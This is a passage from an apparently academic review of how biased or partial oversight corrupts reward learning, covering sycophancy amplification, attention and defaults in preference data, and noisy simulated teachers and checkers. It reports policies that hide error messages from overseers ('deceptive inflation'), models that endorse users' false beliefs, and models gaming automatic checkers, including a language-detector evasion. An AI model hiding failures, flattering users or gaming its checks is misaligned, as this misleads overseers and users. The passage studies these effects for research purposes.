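Passing the cycle test doesn't show that the scores are right either. Suppose attention is constant but each response i has its own appeal $b_i$, perhaps because of a familiar format, and the default for a pair is the difference in appeal. Every cycle then adds up to zero, and the fitted score is

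$$\beta R_i+b_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the true score. The fit reproduces every win rate while mixing quality with appeal. The test can detect attention that varies from pair to pair, but not a consistent bias. A failed test doesn't prove that attention is the cause either, since cycles can also arise when the developer pools people with different tastes, as probably happens in the public votes on chatbots where Xing found some.

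### Reward, attention and defaults can stand in for one another

A better statistical model can't solve the problem, because comparisons alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. Choose any scores $v_i$ at all and any attention multipliers $\beta_{ij}$, then set the default for each pair to

$$b_{ij}=\ell(i,j)-\beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j).$$

The model now reproduces every win rate exactly. In the example above, we could call C the best response and attribute its losses to defaults. This extends the two-world argument to any number of responses. Prior beliefs can favour one explanation over another, but if those beliefs are wrong, the answers will never correct them.

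If there are no defaults, the majority answer for each compared pair is right, so the answers show which response is better but not by how much. For example, true scores of 2, 1 and 0 can produce the same answers as true scores of 100, 1 and 0 if the attention multipliers differ. The ranking may be enough for a chatbot, but it is not enough to maximise expected score when outcomes involve chance. If attention is also the same for every pair, the ratios of the score differences can be recovered.

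Low attention is costly even when the learner knows β and there are no defaults. Suppose it has to decide whether one response is better or worse than another by a known amount δ. To limit the chance of error to a in either case, it needs at least

$$n\ge\frac{4(1-2a)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

answers. With δ = 1 and a 5% chance of error, the minimum is 4 answers if β = 1, 324 if β = 0.1, and 32,400 if β = 0.01. If β = 0, no number is enough. For nearly even pairs, an attention multiplier of β has the same cost as random slips with 1 − 2η = β, so β = 0.2 is as expensive as reversing 40% of the answers. But slips at one rate shrink all margins alike, whereas attention can shrink the important ones most.

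This also weakens the usual advice to ask about the pairs where the learner is most uncertain. If the overseer's answers on a pair split evenly because the overseer can't see the difference, each answer contains almost no information, and a learner that follows this advice may ask many questions about such pairs. Xing proves that choosing questions adaptively doesn't remove the limit, which depends on the total information that reaches the learner, not on the number of answers.

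### Changing what the overseer attends to

A developer can remove the effect of some defaults by showing each pair of responses in both orders. If the overseer picks X 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the log odds are 0.85 and 0. Their average, 0.42, corresponds to a 60% preference for X without the effect of order. This assumes that coming first raises the log odds of either response by the same amount. Averaging doesn't remove defaults that depend on the response itself, such as on its tone.

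For those, the formula suggests another experiment. Give some overseers more time, or tools for checking facts, so that their attention rises from β to β′ while the default stays the same. The log odds then change by

$$(\beta'\Delta+b)-(\beta\Delta+b)=(\beta'-\beta)\Delta,$$

and the default cancels. Since β′ is larger than β, the direction of the change shows which response is better. Suppose overseers in a hurry pick X 70% of the time and careful ones pick it 60% of the time. The log odds have fallen from 0.85 to 0.41, so Δ is negative and Y is better, even though most careful overseers still choose X. If X were better, its share would have risen. The experiment can also tell a hidden difference from a close one, because extra attention moves a hidden pair away from an even split and leaves a truly equal pair where it was.

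The procedure's weak point is its assumption that the default stays the same. More time may make a confident tone less persuasive, and X would then lose votes even if it were better. An assistant that argues for one response may change the default more than it changes the overseer's attention. A developer would have to test the procedure on pairs with known answers before relying on it elsewhere.

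Response times are an easier source of information to collect. People tend to take longer over close pairs, and Xing found this pattern in a visual task. A slow answer is ambiguous, however, because people may also slow down when a difference is large but hard to find.

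## What happens when a policy is optimised against mistaken judgements

A biased reward model does no harm until someone uses it to train or select behaviour. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that scores highly only because the overseer overrates it. The size of the effect follows from the formula behind DPO. Let t = 1/β be the strength of the reweighting, where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy that training aims for is then

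$$\pi_t(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}}{Z_t},$$

where Z_t is the average of $e^{t\,r}$ over the starting model's responses.

Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model endorses it in 10% of its responses and corrects it in the rest. The overseers like responses that support the user, so the reward model gives every endorsing response one point more than every correcting one. If t = 3, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by e³, or about 20. Odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9, and the share of endorsements rises from 10% to 69%. The share would be 23% with t = 1 and 94% with t = 5. A one-point difference means that overseers are predicted to prefer the endorsing response in only 73% of comparisons, but strong training can make the model endorse the belief almost every time.

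*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being sycophantic.

### How far a behaviour spreads

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, generalise this calculation to any feature of a response. Let g(y) measure the feature, for example 1 if the response endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their covariance theorem states that

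$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{t\,r}\big)}{Z_t}.$$

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the feature tend to get larger weights $e^{t\,r}$. The proof starts from the new average of g, which is E[g e^{tr}]/Z_t, with the expectation taken over the starting model's responses. Subtracting the old average, E[g], leaves (E[g e^{tr}] − E[g]·E[e^{tr}])/Z_t, and the numerator is the covariance by definition. In the example above, the covariance is 1.72 and Z_t is 2.91, so the share rises by 59 percentage points, from 10% to 69%.

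For a yes-or-no feature, the change equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z_t, where p is the starting share of responses with the feature, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of responses with and without it. Shapira and colleagues point out that p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model is confident about the facts, which leaves little to amplify. But this protection weakens as optimisation gets stronger. If one response in a thousand initially endorses the belief, t = 3 raises the share to 2%, while t = 10 raises it to 96%.

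When t is small, $e^{t\,r}$ is close to 1 + t·r, so the change is roughly t times the covariance between g and the reward. Sycophancy on a prompt then rises if endorsing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. This *mean-gap condition* is easy to check, but it is reliable only for weak optimisation, because the effect of strong optimisation depends on the very highest scores. Suppose every endorsing response scores 1, while corrections score 0 nine times in ten and 3 otherwise. The mean gap favours endorsement by 0.7 points. Starting from 10%, the share of endorsements rises to 12% at t = 0.5 but falls to 2% at t = 2, where the corrections that score 3 make up most responses. Similarly, a reward model that favours corrections on average can still increase the share of endorsements under strong optimisation if a few endorsements score extremely high.

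A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by generating N responses and returning the one with the highest score. For this *best-of-N* selection, the change in the average of g is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big),$$

where U(y) is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than y. Only the ranking of the responses matters here. If every endorsement outranks every correction, whether by a full point or a hundredth of a point, the user gets an endorsement whenever the N candidates include one. With a starting share of 10%, that happens 34% of the time for N = 4 and 81% of the time for N = 16.

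### When the overseers' answers favour agreement

The mean gap has to come from the overseers' comparisons, and only pairs with one endorsing and one correcting response can create it. Shapira and colleagues summarise these mixed pairs by the average log odds that the overseers choose the endorsement:

$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\Pr(y_1\succ y_0)}{\Pr(y_0\succ y_1)}\right],$$

where y₁ is an endorsing response and y₀ a correcting one, both drawn from the starting model. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and data are unlimited, the log odds for each pair equal the difference between the two fitted scores, so B is the mean gap. A positive B therefore means that weak optimisation increases sycophancy on that prompt.

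Counting votes isn't enough to find the sign of B. Suppose 95% of endorsing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so bad that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. The overseers then choose the endorsement in 57% of mixed pairs, yet

$$B=0.95\times0.41-0.05\times9.21\approx-0.08,$$

so weak optimisation makes endorsements rarer. Such cases exist however often the endorsements win, as long as the rare losses are lopsided enough.

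If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, B may have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct four responses for which B is 0.32 but the fitted scores favour correction by 0.07 points. They also prove that a positive B still implies a positive mean gap if B is large compared with the model's error. For example, if all the true and predicted win rates in mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 3 percentage points on average, the proof requires B to exceed 0.33, which corresponds to choosing the endorsement 58% of the time.

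This bias favours whatever the user believes. It can favour both a user who thinks a tax cut would work and one who thinks it would fail, so balancing the data between the two sides of a debate doesn't remove it. Overseers may have this bias because they like responses that feel supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses.

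### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues then work out how little a developer would have to change to keep training from increasing sycophancy. Among all the policies that endorse a false belief no more often than the starting model does, they look for the one closest to the ordinary trained policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. There is exactly one. A developer can obtain it by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every endorsing response:

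$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\frac1t\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}.$$

In the opening example, m₁/m₀ is e³ and t is 3, so λ is 1. The penalty cancels the extra point and returns the share of endorsements to 10%. If corrections already have the larger average weight, the penalty is zero and training is unchanged. When scores vary within each group, λ depends on t, so a penalty chosen for light training may be too small for heavy training.

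The penalty only returns sycophancy to its level before training, so a model that endorsed 10% of false beliefs would still endorse 10%. The penalty also requires a detector that can tell when a prompt contains a false belief and when a response endorses it. People often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn the endorsements that the detector misses. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single one that holds sycophancy steady on average. They haven't tested it, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

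### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure how often reward models score agreement above accuracy, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from public datasets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They added either a user's hesitant wrong guess or a challenge to the assistant's answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They scored the responses with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses generated to support the user scored higher on average than those generated to be accurate. The share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

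They then checked whether these gaps predict the effect of optimisation. As N grew, best-of-N selection became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The prompts had been sorted using responses that other models were instructed to write, so the result shows that the gap carries over to what a model writes without such instructions. Some match was expected, though, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses. A model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

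The figure of 30–40% is only a rough guide to reward models in general. The two sets of instructions may have changed the tone of the responses as well as their content, so part of the gap could come from reward models scoring encouraging responses higher. Not every prompt contains a false belief, since one asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. Companies also use larger reward models trained on private data.

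### Overseers who see only part of a run

Sycophancy can arise even when the overseer has read the entire response. In other cases, the overseer's values are sound but they don't see everything that happened. A system that installs software, for example, may leave only a log for the overseer to read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that the overseer forms a belief B(τ | o), the probability that trajectory τ lies behind the log o. The overseer values the log at the average true reward of the trajectories that could have produced it, and compares two logs according to

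$$\Pr(o\succ o')=\sigma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim B(\cdot\mid o)}[G(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim B(\cdot\mid o')}[G(\tau)]\Big),$$

where G(τ) is the true reward of the whole trajectory. A standard learner ignores the belief and treats the answers as judgements of the trajectories themselves. With unlimited comparisons, it learns each trajectory's *apparent reward*, the value the overseer assigns to its log, and then finds the policy whose logs look best. DPO has the same problem.

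In one example, the system installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The system can also suppress error messages. Suppose the overseer considers a hidden failure one point worse than an open one. If the log mentions only the driver, the overseer can't tell whether the system stopped there or hid a failure. The table compares two overseers, one who thinks there is a 50% chance that such a log hides a failure and one who thinks the chance is 90%. In both cases, the CUDA installation is assumed to succeed half the time.

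| What the system does after installing the driver | True reward | Apparent reward, 50% suspicion | Apparent reward, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The less suspicious overseer values the ambiguous log at −2, while an open failure is worth −4 in total. Hiding errors therefore looks better than reporting them, and training selects it even though its actual reward is lower. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it relative to a reference policy if the overseer overestimates its runs by more on average and its apparent reward is higher. Here the overseer overestimates the policy that hides errors by 1.5 points on average and doesn't overestimate the open one.

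Hiding errors benefits the policy whenever the overseer's suspicion that errors have been hidden from the log is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for a hidden failure. To remove this benefit, the overseer's suspicion must be above 83% when r = 1, but only above 20% when r = 20.

An overseer's suspicion can also lead training to select a worse policy. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the driver and earn 1 point. The overseer with 90% suspicion values the resulting log at −4.4. Openly attempting the installation earns −2.5 on average, and the overseer sees exactly what happened, so training selects the attempt. This is *overjustification*, in which a policy reduces the overseer's average underestimation of it but earns less true reward. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting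 explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

A second installation task shows how changing one detail of the overseer's belief can switch the result from one failure to the other. The system installs the programming language Python, worth 1 point, and can then add NumPy, a mathematics library worth 5 more. A failed attempt at NumPy loses 1 point. A successful installation normally prints nothing, but the system can choose a verbose option that prints a long report instead. Suppose the report deducts 1 point because the overseer doesn't want to read it, and NumPy installs successfully half the time. The best policy installs it quietly and earns 3 points on average. If the overseer thinks the chance that silence means success is only 10%, the silent log looks worth 1.5 points, and training selects the verbose option, which earns 2.5 on average. If the overseer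 thinks the chance is 90%, the silent log looks worth 5.5 points, and the trained system skips NumPy and earns 1.

Lang and colleagues prove that if each trajectory always produces the same log, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly best policy that doesn't also look best. A policy's apparent reward minus its true reward equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The learned policy has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward than the truly best one, so its overestimate must be larger, its underestimate smaller, or both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate this as an inequality in which the policy's gain from evaluation error is at least as large as its loss of true reward. In the table, the gain from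 hiding errors is 1.5 points and the loss of true reward is 0.5.

In simulations, the CUDA system changed its behaviour exactly at the predicted levels of suspicion. The NumPy system did so in all but four of the settings that Lang and colleagues tried. The problems were tiny and the simulated overseers followed the assumed model, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real training produces such policies.

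### Recovering the true reward from partial views

A learner that knew the overseer's belief could correct for it. This is the kind of outside information that the example of two worlds with identical answers calls for. With unlimited comparisons, the learner knows how the overseer values every log, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues treat the belief as a matrix **B**, which turns the true rewards of trajectories into the values of logs. Another reward function G + G′ fits the answers equally well if **B**G′ = 0. The true reward is therefore recoverable, up to a constant, exactly when

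$$\ker\mathbf B\,\cap\,\operatorname{im}\Gamma=\{0\}.$$

The first set contains every change in rewards that the overseer's answers can't reveal. The second contains every reward function for whole trajectories that is a sum of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the overlap the *ambiguity*.

There is no ambiguity in the NumPy example. The silent log shows only an average of the value of stopping after Python and the value of installing NumPy quietly, weighted by the overseer's belief. But the learner can work out the value of Python by comparing other runs in which NumPy failed, with and without Python. Since the learner also knows the overseer's belief, it can then calculate the value of the quiet installation from the average.

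In the CUDA example, by contrast, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system would have hidden an error, and no other log helps to distinguish the two cases. All the overseer's answers fit a reward function that gives an enormous bonus for success with error messages suppressed, balanced by a lower value for ordinary success. A learner with a perfect model of the overseer could still adopt this reward function and hide errors. In another example, some of the reward functions that fit the answers lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the problem would.

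Lang and colleagues compared a standard learner with one that knew the overseer's belief in four settings, two from a CUDA example and two from a NumPy example. The standard learner never found the best policy, while the informed one found it in three settings. They attribute one success to luck because the CUDA example remains ambiguous, so only the two NumPy settings are evidence for the method. They also prove that, without ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes at most a proportional error in the inferred reward, although the constant can be large.

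Nobody could write down a probability for every possible trajectory behind a long log. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people think in terms of features instead. If ε_i(o) is the strength of feature i that the overseer believes is present in observation o, and R_i is the value of that feature, the overseer's evaluation is

$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(o)=\sum_i \varepsilon_i(o)\,R_i.$$

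The learner has the evaluations and the believed strengths, so it can solve these equations for the values. It then applies those values to the features actually present. The method recovers the true reward if every trajectory's true features are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the overseer believes they have seen.

For instance, suppose only four features of a program matter: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The overseer evaluates four programs. One has a vulnerability, but the overseer misses it and evaluates the program as if it were only valid. The overseer then believes that none of the four programs has a vulnerability, so the learner can't infer the value of vulnerabilities from the evaluations and could even conclude that they are good. Suppose the overseer also evaluates a fifth program and notices that it has a vulnerability. If they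 value a valid program at 1 and this one at −4, a vulnerability must be worth −5. The learner can apply that value to the vulnerability that the overseer missed. The overseer therefore needs to catch only some vulnerabilities, provided the learner knows which ones they caught.

Lang and Forré show that a learner that models the overseer's beliefs doesn't need the overseer's exact features. It can use any larger set from which a linear formula recovers both the features that are present and those the overseer believes are present. The learner may need more data, because a larger set can leave more ambiguity. They propose taking these features from the internal representations of large AI models, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. For simplicity, it also assumes that the overseer gives exact numbers, and it leaves comparisons to an appendix. Li and colleagues object to belief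 models because someone has to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks. They prefer to train a second model to inspect the full run and report deception.

### Means treated as ends

An overseer who sees everything and makes no factual mistakes can still give answers that a standard learner misinterprets. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it but want to stay healthy. If she dislikes it, an assistant that assumes she likes it will keep serving her vegetables when a healthy dessert would suit her better. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how bad the results can be when a learner mistakes a means for an end in this way.

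Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

| State | Reward per step | Effect of "move" | Effect of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with small probability ε | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The instrumental goal earns −1 point per step and is worthwhile only because it leads to the terminal goal. The best policy always moves. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average (15 in the common state and one in each of the other two) and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, which earns −1 per step in the long run.

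People who compare short clips usually consider what will happen next. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that the overseer judges a clip by the rewards earned so far plus the *long-run value* V of its last state. V is the total by which future rewards under the best policy exceed that policy's average. If V is set to zero in the common state, it is 16.8 at the instrumental goal and 18.9 at the terminal goal. The instrumental goal is nearly as valuable because it is only one step from the terminal goal.

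The standard method assumes that the overseer adds up only the rewards in the clip. Consider two one-step clips that start in the same state s and end in different states, s₁ and s₂. The reward for s cancels, so the overseer's answers depend on V(s₁) − V(s₂). The learner explains the same answers by a difference in reward, so it concludes that

$$\hat r(s_1)-\hat r(s_2)=V(s_1)-V(s_2).$$

If the comparisons link all the states, directly or indirectly, the fitted reward $\hat r$ equals V plus a constant. Under this reward, staying at the instrumental goal earns 16.8 points per step. Going round the cycle earns an average of only (16.8 + 18.9)/17 = 2.1 points per step, because the policy spends most of its time in the common state. The optimised policy therefore stays at the instrumental goal indefinitely, where its true reward is −1 per step. This happens for every ε between 0 and 1 as long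 as M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.08 for ε = 1/15.

Longer clips produce a blend of reward and value, which doesn't solve the problem. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the policy gets stuck once value makes up about 13% of the blend. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

Marklund and colleagues trace the effect to two properties of the environment. The agent can't visit high-reward states often, and it can easily remain in states that have low reward but high value. Ibarz and colleagues reported a real case in 2018 in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get past a ladder to fetch a key and complete the level. The learned reward function rewarded reaching the top rung, and the trained agent stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist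 for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If the reward model gives credit whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and a cured patient stops coming, the system may never move on to longer exercises.

The theorems cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result for future work. They expect their exact definition of the blend to be too strict for real reward models, but still expect anticipation of future rewards to influence these models heavily. The outcome also depends heavily on what the overseer anticipates. Knox and colleagues had earlier considered a learned reward equal to the *advantage* of each action, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. Always moving would then earn 0 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal would earn about −2.1, so the best policy would remain best. But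 their agents performed poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

### When optimisation still improves the true reward

The covariance theorem holds for any bounded feature, so g can also be the true reward, u. Optimisation then improves the true reward exactly when u has a positive covariance with $e^{t\,r}$. For weak optimisation this means a positive covariance with r. If the learned reward is r = u + b, where b is the overseer's bias, the condition becomes

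$$\mathrm{Var}(u)+\mathrm{Cov}(u,b)>0.$$

A biased overseer therefore still helps unless the bias favours bad responses strongly enough to outweigh the real differences in quality. If b is independent of u in the starting model, training raises u exactly as much as it would with an unbiased overseer at the same t, but the feature the overseer is biased towards also becomes more common. A preference for bullet points might have this effect if bullet points neither help nor harm the reader.

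In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, the reward models favoured corrections on most prompts, and best-of-N selection on those prompts made sycophancy less common. Partial observation isn't always harmful either. In the CUDA example with a 50% success rate, the overseer with 90% suspicion gets the policy with the highest true reward. If an overseer knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about each log, their overestimates and underestimates would cancel on average, so apparent and true reward would agree for every policy. Lang and colleagues consider such an overseer unrealistic.

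If the overseer's evaluation of every policy is off by at most e points, an inequality from Li and colleagues implies that the policy that looks best to the overseer earns at most 2e points less than the best policy. Switching to that policy is therefore an improvement whenever the starting policy falls short of the best by more than 2e points. This guarantee does not help in the three-state example, where the fitted reward overrates staying at the instrumental goal by nearly 18 points per step.

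The effect of a given bias can depend on how far optimisation goes. Suppose 80% of a model's responses are useless, 19% are good and 1% are deceptive. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the deceptive responses fool the overseer, who scores the three kinds 0, 1 and 2.

| Strength t | Good responses | Deceptive responses | Overseer's average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
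| 1 | 37% | 5% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 51% | 20% | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 44% | 47% | 1.37 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 25% | 73% | 1.71 | −0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces useless responses with good ones, because deceptive responses are rare. Later, it replaces good responses with deceptive ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that, as t increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between u and r among the current policy's responses. This covariance becomes negative between t = 1 and t = 2, and the average true reward then starts to fall. The overseer's average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell when to stop.

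## Experiments with simulated overseers whose mistakes are known

When a person trains a system by comparisons, nobody has the true reward to measure the result against, so researchers replace the person with a program. They take a task that already has a reward, such as a video game with a score, and hide the reward from the learner. The program uses that reward to answer the comparisons. Researchers can then make the program err in a chosen way and measure the damage with the hidden reward.

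### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used this design in 2017 for eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games. Their simulated overseer made no mistakes. It compared two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one with more reward, or declared a tie if the rewards were equal. Contractors compared the same kind of clips after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. The researchers also removed hints from the tasks, such as ending a run when the robot falls over, which would have signaled to the learner that falling is bad.

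With 700 simulated answers per task, the learner nearly matched one trained on the true reward on all the robotics tasks. With 1,400, it did slightly better than the one trained on the true reward, perhaps because the fitted reward function also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human answers worked better, apparently because people had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

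The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated answers, the learner matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but it never matched it on Breakout and Space Invaders. The contractors gave 5,500 answers per game, which were often about as useful as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because the contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace. In Qbert, the learner with human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the learner trained on their answers outscored the one trained on the game's own score.

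The overseer gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and each experiment took 30 minutes to five hours of their time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, or less than a cent each. Lambert estimates that a judgment of a chatbot's responses costs a dollar or more. The results with human overseers are less certain than those with simulated ones, because they come from a single run per task and one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the robotics tasks. Still, they show that people differ from a perfect overseer in helpful ways as well as harmful ones.

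### Choosing which clips to compare

Christiano and colleagues asked about uncertain pairs, as the theoretical algorithms do, but measured uncertainty more roughly. They fitted three reward models to different random samples of the answers, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random, possibly because some uncertain pairs are unimportant. For example, the models' predictions may differ on two ways of falling over when the policy will soon stop falling over.

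The timing of the questions also mattered. When the researchers asked all their questions at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, one such learner avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The simulated overseer had answered every question correctly, but its answers covered only early behaviour, so they were a poor guide to judging what the policy did later.

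The learner gained more information from a comparison of two longer clips than from a comparison of two single frames, but less per frame. People also needed some time to understand the situation in even the shortest clip. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length at which judging time had begun to grow in proportion to clip length.

Careful selection did better than random selection in a recent experiment with language models. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), one of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards that Gupta and Joshi (2026) review in *Checking the Checkers*, examines training that counts a model's majority answer to each problem as correct. Such training reinforces any mistake that most of the model's answers share. Supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented training from collapsing when the method chose the problems, but not when they were chosen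 at random.

### Imperfect simulated teachers

A perfect overseer is unrealistic, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark in which the simulated overseer, or "teacher", has known faults. Its probability of choosing clip 1 over clip 2 is

$$\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^{(1)}-\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^{(2)}\Big]\Big),$$

where r_t is the true reward at step t. As in Xing's model of attention, β sets how strongly the true difference affects the answer. The number γ sets how much the teacher remembers of the earlier part of a clip. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time.

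| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always chooses the clip with the higher total reward |
| Inconsistent | Follows the Bradley–Terry model, with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of otherwise perfect answers |
| Short-sighted | Uses γ = 0.9, so a reward ten steps before the end counts for 35% |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip reaches a minimum reward |
| Undecided | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |

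The experiments covered two learners on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. One learner, PrefPPO, is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. The other, PEBBLE, first explores without feedback, so that the first questions compare varied behaviour, and it rescores its old experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better on most tasks.

Both learners did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and undecided teachers, but often did badly with the inconsistent and mistaken ones. Lee and colleagues don't place the short-sighted teacher in either group in their summary. By the formula for random slips, reversing 10% of the answers should increase the number of comparisons needed by 56%. The benchmark fixes the number of questions, so a learner would score lower even if it only needed more answers.

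When the task was to make a four-legged robot walk, the skipping and undecided teachers were more useful than the perfect one. This is probably because a perfect teacher's answers never show how large the difference between two options is, whereas an answer of "equal" shows that it is small.

These faults are simpler than a person's, because each teacher has only one and no teacher favours an irrelevant feature of the behaviour. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to systematic error by making mistakes depend on features of the behaviour. Gupta and Joshi report that such mistakes seriously harmed a leading noise-resistant method in some settings, and that a method with no special defence against noise often did better in those settings.

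### Errors in automatic checkers

The most detailed experiments with injected errors use mathematics problems. A program checks whether a language model's answer is right and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The checker judges each response separately against a known answer, so its rewards aren't preferences, but the experiments still show how its errors affect training.

Let a be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and b the probability that it rejects a right one. If these errors are random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers is

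$$J=1-a-b.$$

When both error rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η, the factor from the theory of random slips. A theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues (2026), which Gupta and Joshi summarise, predicts that a model learns if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and collapses if it is negative. Their experiments with programming tasks fit this prediction, but accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. At J = 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

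Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) in which a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72% when the rewards on 40% of the questions were reversed, and to 76% when none were. However, a Llama model collapsed when the rewards on 30% of the questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random with systematic errors by building them into a perfect checker. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions, with four responses to each. They then tested the trained models on 500 new sums.

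| Error built into the checker | Qwen, correct | OLMo, correct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers with a certain formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
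| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Before training, the models solved 21% and 16% of the sums. Egashira and colleagues call the effect of random errors a delay, because the models keep improving and end up near the ideal result. When training has a fixed length, a delay can still make the final result worse, as OLMo's 80% shows.

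Systematic rejections were surprisingly harmless. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

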